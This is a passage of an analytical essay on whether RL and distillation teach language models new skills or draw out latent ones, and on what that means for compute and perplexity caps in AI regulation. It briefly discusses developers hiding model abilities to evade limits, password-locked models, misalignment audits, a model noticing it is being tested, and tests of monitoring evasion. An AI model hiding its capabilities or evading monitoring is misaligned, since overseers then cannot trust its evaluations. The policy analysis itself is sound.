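Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on tool use, database queries, programming with test feedback, and FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes. The trained agents stayed ahead of their starting models up to 128 attempts, and also on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the starting models had overtaken the trained ones as the number of attempts grew.

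To find the source of the gain, the researchers then put the starting and trained versions of Qwen3-4B in the same situations and compared their next actions. In ordinary situations, the trained version chose better only 46.8% of the time in programming and 42.8% in FrozenLake. After a deliberately inserted mistake, it chose better 67.3% and 65.7% of the time. It completed 38.5% of the programming tasks with an inserted mistake, compared with 22.9% for the starting version.

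Repairing mistakes takes turns, so the advantage disappeared when turns were scarce. This table gives the share of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in eight attempts:

| Share of the full turn limit | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, before training (%) | 34.0 | 43.5 | 47.3 | 48.3 |
| Programming, after training (%) | 29.2 | 48.0 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| FrozenLake, before training (%) | 30.3 | 49.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
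| FrozenLake, after training (%) | 28.7 | 55.1 | 68.1 | 72.4 |

The starting model could already repair some mistakes, so training seems mostly to have made an existing behavior more dependable. Yet the trained agent solved more tasks within 128 attempts. For agents, such an increase is therefore weaker evidence of new skill than it would be on short mathematics problems. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with tools also raised both pass@k and average scores on AIME 2024 and 2025, which don't require tools.

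### Unfamiliar environments

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, tested environments that pretraining seems to have covered poorly. They judged familiarity by how well a model predicted the text describing the environment. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct predicted the printed grid worse than random guessing would. These are its success rates with one attempt and with eight:

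| Training | Sokoban, 1 (%) | Sokoban, 8 (%) | FrozenLake, 1 (%) | FrozenLake, 8 (%) | Sudoku, 1 (%) | Sudoku, 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 47.3 | 17.2 | 49.2 | 1.6 | 11.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.6 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 30.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, with a clearer description | 52.7 | 53.9 | 27.6 | 34.8 | 39.1 | 72.3 |
| Prediction practice first, then the same | 59.8 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 75.0 | 59.6 | 94.9 |

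Ordinary reinforcement learning narrowed what the model could do, much as it did in mathematics. But both success rates rose in two environments whose text was familiar to the model, a household simulation and an online shop.

The third row adds a plainer description of the grid, such as the coordinates of the player and the boxes. Much of the Sudoku gain came from this change, so the model already had some ability that it couldn't show with the original format. For the last row, the researchers let the model act in the environment, replaced its guesses about the current and next state with the true ones, and fine-tuned it on the result. The model had no stronger teacher, but it got new information from the environment about how its actions worked. In FrozenLake, this training helped far more than the plainer description, which suggests that it taught the model something new.

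Both groups used FrozenLake, but reinforcement learning raised coverage for Zhu and colleagues and lowered it for Chen and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues used newer and larger models, which solved more of the game before training. Reinforcement learning may therefore raise an agent's coverage only once the agent understands its surroundings well enough to succeed fairly often, as the mathematics experiments also suggested.

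Agents can apply skills learned in training to new environments. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained search agents with reinforcement learning in fictional worlds that shared no facts with the real one. The agents improved on real search benchmarks, so they must have learned something about how to search. After distillation, Lù and Reddy's 9-billion-parameter student scored 51.5% on ServiceNow, a business platform absent from its fine-tuning data, up from 33.3%. But ServiceNow is widely used, and the model could already do a third of the tasks before fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show whether distillation helps with tools that pretraining never covered.

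The finding that the starting model matters carries over from mathematics to agents fairly well. Training on the 78 LIMI demonstrations added 28 points to GLM-4.5's score but 17 to that of the smaller GLM-4.5-Air, and the web trajectories helped the smallest student least. The idea that a few hundred examples are enough holds only for models that are already capable agents. The evidence is weakest on whether a teacher's trajectories extend what an agent can do. In none of these pass@k studies was a student sampled before and after training on a stronger model's trajectories, and the models trained had at most 8 billion parameters.

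## Would a cap on pretraining compute limit distilled models?

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting model for s1, has 32.5 billion parameters, and Alibaba pretrained it on about 18 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that took

$$6 \times (32.5 \times 10^{9}) \times (18 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.5 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

Muennighoff and colleagues then fine-tuned it for 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 6.9 GPU-hours. If each chip ran at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a realistic 40% of its rated speed, the fine-tuning used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/350,000 of the pretraining compute. An estimate based on the training tokens (five passes over 4.7 million tokens) gives about half as much, so the first estimate is about right.

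Generating the teacher's traces adds a little more compute. Generating text takes about two FLOP per parameter per token. Google hasn't published the size of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, but if it used 100 billion parameters for each token, generating all 59,000 candidate traces would have taken about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. With that included, the total is still less than a fifty-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain the student.

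Even much larger distillation runs use little compute compared with pretraining. Training a 7B student on Guha and colleagues' 1.2 million traces took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.4% of the compute used to pretrain it.

A compute cap therefore affects distillation mainly by restricting the choice of starting model. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have ruled out Qwen2.5-32B but allowed Qwen2.5-7B, which took about 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP. With those 1.2 million traces, the 7B student came within 4 points of DeepSeek's distilled 32B model on AIME 2024, so staying under the cap would have lowered the score only slightly on that exam. But the teacher that produced the traces, QwQ-32B, was above the cap, so this works only if such a teacher already exists. It also takes a lot of traces, since with only 800, a 14B student finished 26 points behind a 32B one.

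### How rules count later training

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares frontier AI laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois. The California and New York laws, like the EU's AI Act, use compute thresholds to decide which models carry extra duties. They don't forbid training above the threshold, but the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would.

| Rule | Threshold | How later training counts |
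|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Added to the original training run |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Added, along with the generation of synthetic data |
| EU guidelines, for modified models | One-third of the original model's training compute | Only the modification counts |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | A separate test for distilled models, at $5 million |
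| Draft by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run | A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training |

SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It counts the compute used in the original run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes the total as cumulative. This stops a developer from splitting one large run into several smaller ones. It makes almost no difference to distillation, because adding one part in 350,000 matters only to a model already at the threshold. The list of what counts does not include the compute used to train the teacher.

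The EU rules come a little closer to counting the teacher's compute. The AI Act's recitals include synthetic data generation in a model's training compute, so the compute used to generate the teacher's traces should count, though the compute used to pretrain the teacher does not. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties, as a rule of thumb, only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, a third is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over 100,000 times what s1 used. The threshold is based on the assumption that a small amount of compute means a small change in the model, which is often wrong for distillation.

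New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. A $5 million threshold would apply to a company distilling its flagship model into a cheaper product, but not to anything like s1, whose 6.9 GPU-hours would cost about $20 at $3 an hour.

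Scher and colleagues' separate limit on post-training has the same problem. Anyone could repeat the s1 fine-tuning run 10,000 times before reaching 10²³ FLOP.

A stricter rule could add the teacher's pretraining compute to the student's. That would reflect where some of the student's ability comes from, but it would be hard to apply. Web pages now contain a lot of text written by language models, so nearly every new model has learned something from earlier ones, and nobody could say how much of each earlier model's compute to count.

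### The argument that a cap limits the student

The case for expecting a cap to restrain distilled models has three premises:

1. A base model limits what its distilled students can do.
2. That limit rises with pretraining compute.
3. A cap holds pretraining compute down.

If all three premises are true, a cap on pretraining compute limits the distilled model even though distillation itself takes almost no compute. Each is partly true, but the exceptions are large enough to matter.

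### Does the base model limit the student?

Training on the LIMO traces improved Qwen1.5 far less than Qwen2.5, so a weak base model can limit the student. The limit is harder to locate, because later training keeps getting better results from similar base models.

The best evidence of this comes from figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares the pretraining loss of several models with what they could do after all their training. A lower pretraining loss means better prediction, and later reinforcement learning doesn't affect it. Capability here means a score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports many of the figures, and the Chinese technology outlet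 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives them more fully:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so their losses aren't comparable with each other.)

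The capability score rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model but gained only 10 points over GPT-4o. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss was about the same for GPT-4 as for GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the progress in between must therefore have come from training after pretraining, although changes in how the models split text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

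These figures show that a base model's limit can be far above anything the first models built on it can do, but they don't refute the first premise. Reinforcement learning may have drawn most of o3's abilities out of a base model like GPT-4o's, as the elicitation view holds, or added them, as the teaching view holds. Loss alone can't distinguish the two views. Some of the gain also comes from inference, since o1 and o3 reason at length before they answer.

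### Does the limit rise with compute?

More pretraining on the same data raises the limit on what a model can gain from later training. Later OLMo-2 checkpoints gained far more than earlier ones from identical reinforcement learning. Across different models, though, compute predicts that limit only roughly. A cap would treat Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B almost identically, since they took about 7.2 × 10²³ and 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP to pretrain. But after fine-tuning on the same 100,000 traces, the Qwen student scored 17 points higher than the Llama student on AIME 2024.

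Developers also get better models from the same compute each year. Qwen3-4B-Instruct has 4 billion parameters, and Alibaba pretrained the Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, a quarter of the compute behind s1-32B. Yet Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 45.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 26.7% for s1-32B without budget forcing. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have banned s1-32B but allowed the higher-scoring Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Part of the improvement probably came from teacher models, since Alibaba used its larger Qwen3 models to train the smaller ones.

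Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continues for three years after a cap takes effect, the same compute will go further by a factor of

$$2^{36/8} \approx 23$$

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then match one that takes 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. That factor of 23 is uncertain, and across the study's range of halving times it could be as low as about 6 (14 months) or as high as about 150 (5 months).

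Anthropic's recent models suggest that progress has not slowed. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier, and that many took considerably less. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier with no run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its internal research. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for lowering the threshold for large developers' legal duties to 10²⁵ FLOP.

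In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user backslashN notes that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning and calls it really bad news for treaties that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Nesov guesses that the first version of Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that the training improvements of 2026 would let someone match it with about 10²⁶. Nesov's point about "most" is correct, but the compute estimates are an outsider's guesses.

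The disclosure weakens the case for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP more than for the one Scher and colleagues propose, which is 100 times lower. If the compute requirement halves every eight months, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now will need less than 10²⁴ in about four and a half years. A cap of 10²⁴ would therefore delay such models by several years but not prevent them permanently. Scher and colleagues' draft would also restrict research on more efficient training, which would lengthen the delay if governments could enforce that restriction.

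Some of this apparent efficiency comes from compute used elsewhere. Kaplan adds that AI development still needs enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A student's total also leaves out the compute used to train its teachers, as with Olmo 3. A cap that also stopped developers from building new large teachers might therefore slow progress at fixed compute.

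### What a cap leaves free

A cap on new training runs would not affect models that already exist. Alibaba and DeepSeek have published the parameters of Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3-Base, both of which took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Anyone who has a copy can distil into it without pretraining anything. Students would be limited by the best public base models, which may allow well more than a new model could reach under the cap.

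The cap also doesn't limit inference compute. Writing a 10,000-token response with a 7.6-billion-parameter model takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so a single training run at the cap uses as much compute as more than six billion such responses. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the base model solved 10.2% of held-out competition problems in one attempt and 69.1% within 256 attempts. A user with a reliable checker could get the higher figure without further training. In software and mathematics, programs that run tests or check proofs do this checking. Without a checker, extra attempts help much less, as the majority vote in the s1 experiment showed.

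Developers can also turn inference into training data by sampling a model many times, keeping the answers that pass a check, and fine-tuning the same model on them. The EU's count should include the compute for those samples, because it covers synthetic data. SB 53 doesn't mention data generation, but a court or regulator might decide that its wording covers it.

### Setting the cap by what can be elicited

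The elicitation view suggests that a cap works better than one would expect from how little compute distillation takes. But if latent ability is easy to draw out, a model below the cap may be able to do far more than it shows, and a cap based on what models show will be too high.

If regulators in early 2025 had wanted to keep models below 50% on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's pretraining compute would have looked safe, because the model scored 26.7% in Muennighoff and colleagues' test. A few weeks later, anyone with 1,000 traces and about $20 could have raised its score to 50.0%. The parameters were already public by then, so regulators could not have recalled them.

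A cap has to leave room for such gains. Say that a dangerous ability currently appears, without special effort, in models that take $C_d$ FLOP to train. Let $e$ be the factor by which the best later training makes up for missing pretraining compute, and let $a$ be the factor by which algorithms improve each year. For the cap to hold for $t$ years, it has to satisfy

$$C_{\text{cap}} \le \frac{C_d}{e \, a^{t}}$$

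If $C_d$ is 10²⁶ FLOP, an eight-month halving time makes $a$ about 2.8. With an invented value of 10 for $e$, a cap meant to last three years would have to be about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1/200 of $C_d$. Such a cap would have ruled out Qwen2.5-7B and many other models that nobody considers dangerous.

Regulators could estimate part of $e$ before they set the cap. They could sample existing models many times with a reliable checker, then fine-tune them on good traces and test them again. This would show what current methods can draw out, but regulators would have to guess how much to allow for methods not yet invented. In mid-2024, a tester working with GPT-4o could hardly have known how to get o3's level of performance from a base model with the same loss, and OpenAI released o3 within a year.

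### Elicitation, teaching and mixtures under a cap

How much a cap restrains a student depends on how much of the teacher's ability carries over. A simple model makes the difference clear. Let $B$ be the highest level that elicitation alone can draw from the student, $T$ the level of a stronger teacher, and $w$ the share of the gap between them that distillation closes. The student then reaches

$$S = B + w\,(T - B)$$

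With pure elicitation, $w$ is 0 and the teacher's level doesn't matter. With pure teaching, $w$ is 1 and the student's pretraining doesn't matter. Suppose the teacher is at 150 on some scale of ability, and a cap lowers $B$ from 120 to 100:

| | Student without the cap | Student with the cap | Effect of the cap | Gain under the cap if the teacher improves by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure elicitation ($w = 0$) | 120 | 100 | −20 | 0 |
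| Even mixture ($w = 0.5$) | 135 | 125 | −10 | 5 |
| Pure teaching ($w = 1$) | 150 | 150 | 0 | 10 |

If distillation only draws out ability the base model already has, the cap fully limits every student, and regulators don't need to control access to teachers or traces. Their main problem is estimating $B$, since most of it may be hidden.

If distillation only teaches new skill, a cap on pretraining compute would not keep weaker developers from catching up with the strongest teacher available. They would need only access to the teacher or a copy of its reasoning traces, and large sets of traces are already public. But if the cap also applied to new teachers, it would slow progress beyond today's best models. Regulators worried mainly about the spread of existing abilities would have to restrict the teachers, for example by limiting who can use them or by keeping their full reasoning traces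 private.

Under a mixture, the cap could reduce the student's performance as much as under pure elicitation. The simple model treats $w$ as constant, but a student with weaker pretraining may also learn less from the same teacher. If lowering $B$ from 120 to 100 reduced $w$ from 0.5 to 0.3, the student under the cap would reach 115, instead of 125 with a constant $w$. The cap would then lower its result by 20 points, as much as under pure elicitation. The failure of the LIMO traces on Qwen1.5 suggests that $w$ can fall close to zero when a student has learned too little in pretraining.

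The number of traces also matters, since students with 7 and 8 billion parameters gained far more from at least 100,000 traces than from small sets. A cap may therefore work well against someone with a thousand traces but poorly against someone with a million. Nobody has measured $w$ for students that differ only in how much compute went into their pretraining, so how much a particular cap would restrain a particular student is unknown.

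### Limiting perplexity instead of compute

In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit, based on perplexity, which is pretraining loss expressed on a different scale (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Developers would agree on a level of perplexity and not go below it until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

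A perplexity limit would fix the main weakness of a compute cap. If better algorithms or data produce a stronger base model with the same compute, its perplexity falls and it gets closer to the limit. The same should happen if a developer trains a base model on a teacher's text or probabilities, as long as this improves its predictions on the test data. A perplexity limit is therefore meant to restrict the base model directly, and how much it would achieve depends on the first premise of the cap argument.

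Pachocki also published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. An unreleased model from November reached 0.732, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability given to the correct next token was about 48% for the unreleased model and 40% for GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape could be an artifact of the measurement, and that OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

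OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

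Kaplan's reply on December 4 praised OpenAI for publishing the data but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit.

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5, which has a capability score of 137, but allowed o3, which scores 149. Faisal reports that Kaplan concludes loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. Loss also doesn't reflect gains from distillation after pretraining, because it is measured on the base model and stays the same however many traces the developer later uses to fine-tune that model.

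Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it should. According to 机器之心, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or use test data that doesn't match the training data. None of this has to weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. They suggest that auditors could read the training code and data, and might also fine-tune the model to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Auditors would then face the same problem as testers of the password-locked models, and the developer would have a reason to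 hide the abilities well.

Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push labs toward smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. Anthropic audited four models that went through post-training together, and the ones with stronger base models showed less misaligned behavior. Their misalignment scores, where lower is better, ranged from 3.19 for the smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to notice that it was being tested. Kaplan also acknowledges that a stronger base model is harder to monitor because it can do more without writing out its reasoning.

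Larsen and colleagues are more favorable to the proposal, though they share some of these doubts. They think post-training alone could plausibly turn current base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the limit. They also warn that labs would keep discovering better pretraining methods and could use them all at once if the limit were lifted or broken. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic raises a similar concern. Larsen and colleagues would still adopt a perplexity limit, because it would slow development in the meantime and labs could add other limits later. Kaplan's objections show that a perplexity limit is incomplete, but it could still be useful because it would take away one way for labs to progress, even if later training could still bring large gains.

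Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: the capability of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring the finished model counts any gain from distillation, so there is no need to decide whether the gain was elicited or taught. This works best for models that stay on their developer's servers. If the developer publishes the parameters, anyone can distil into the model later, so its score at release will not show how capable it could become. Before publishing, the developer would have to fine-tune the model on the best available traces and measure that version as well.
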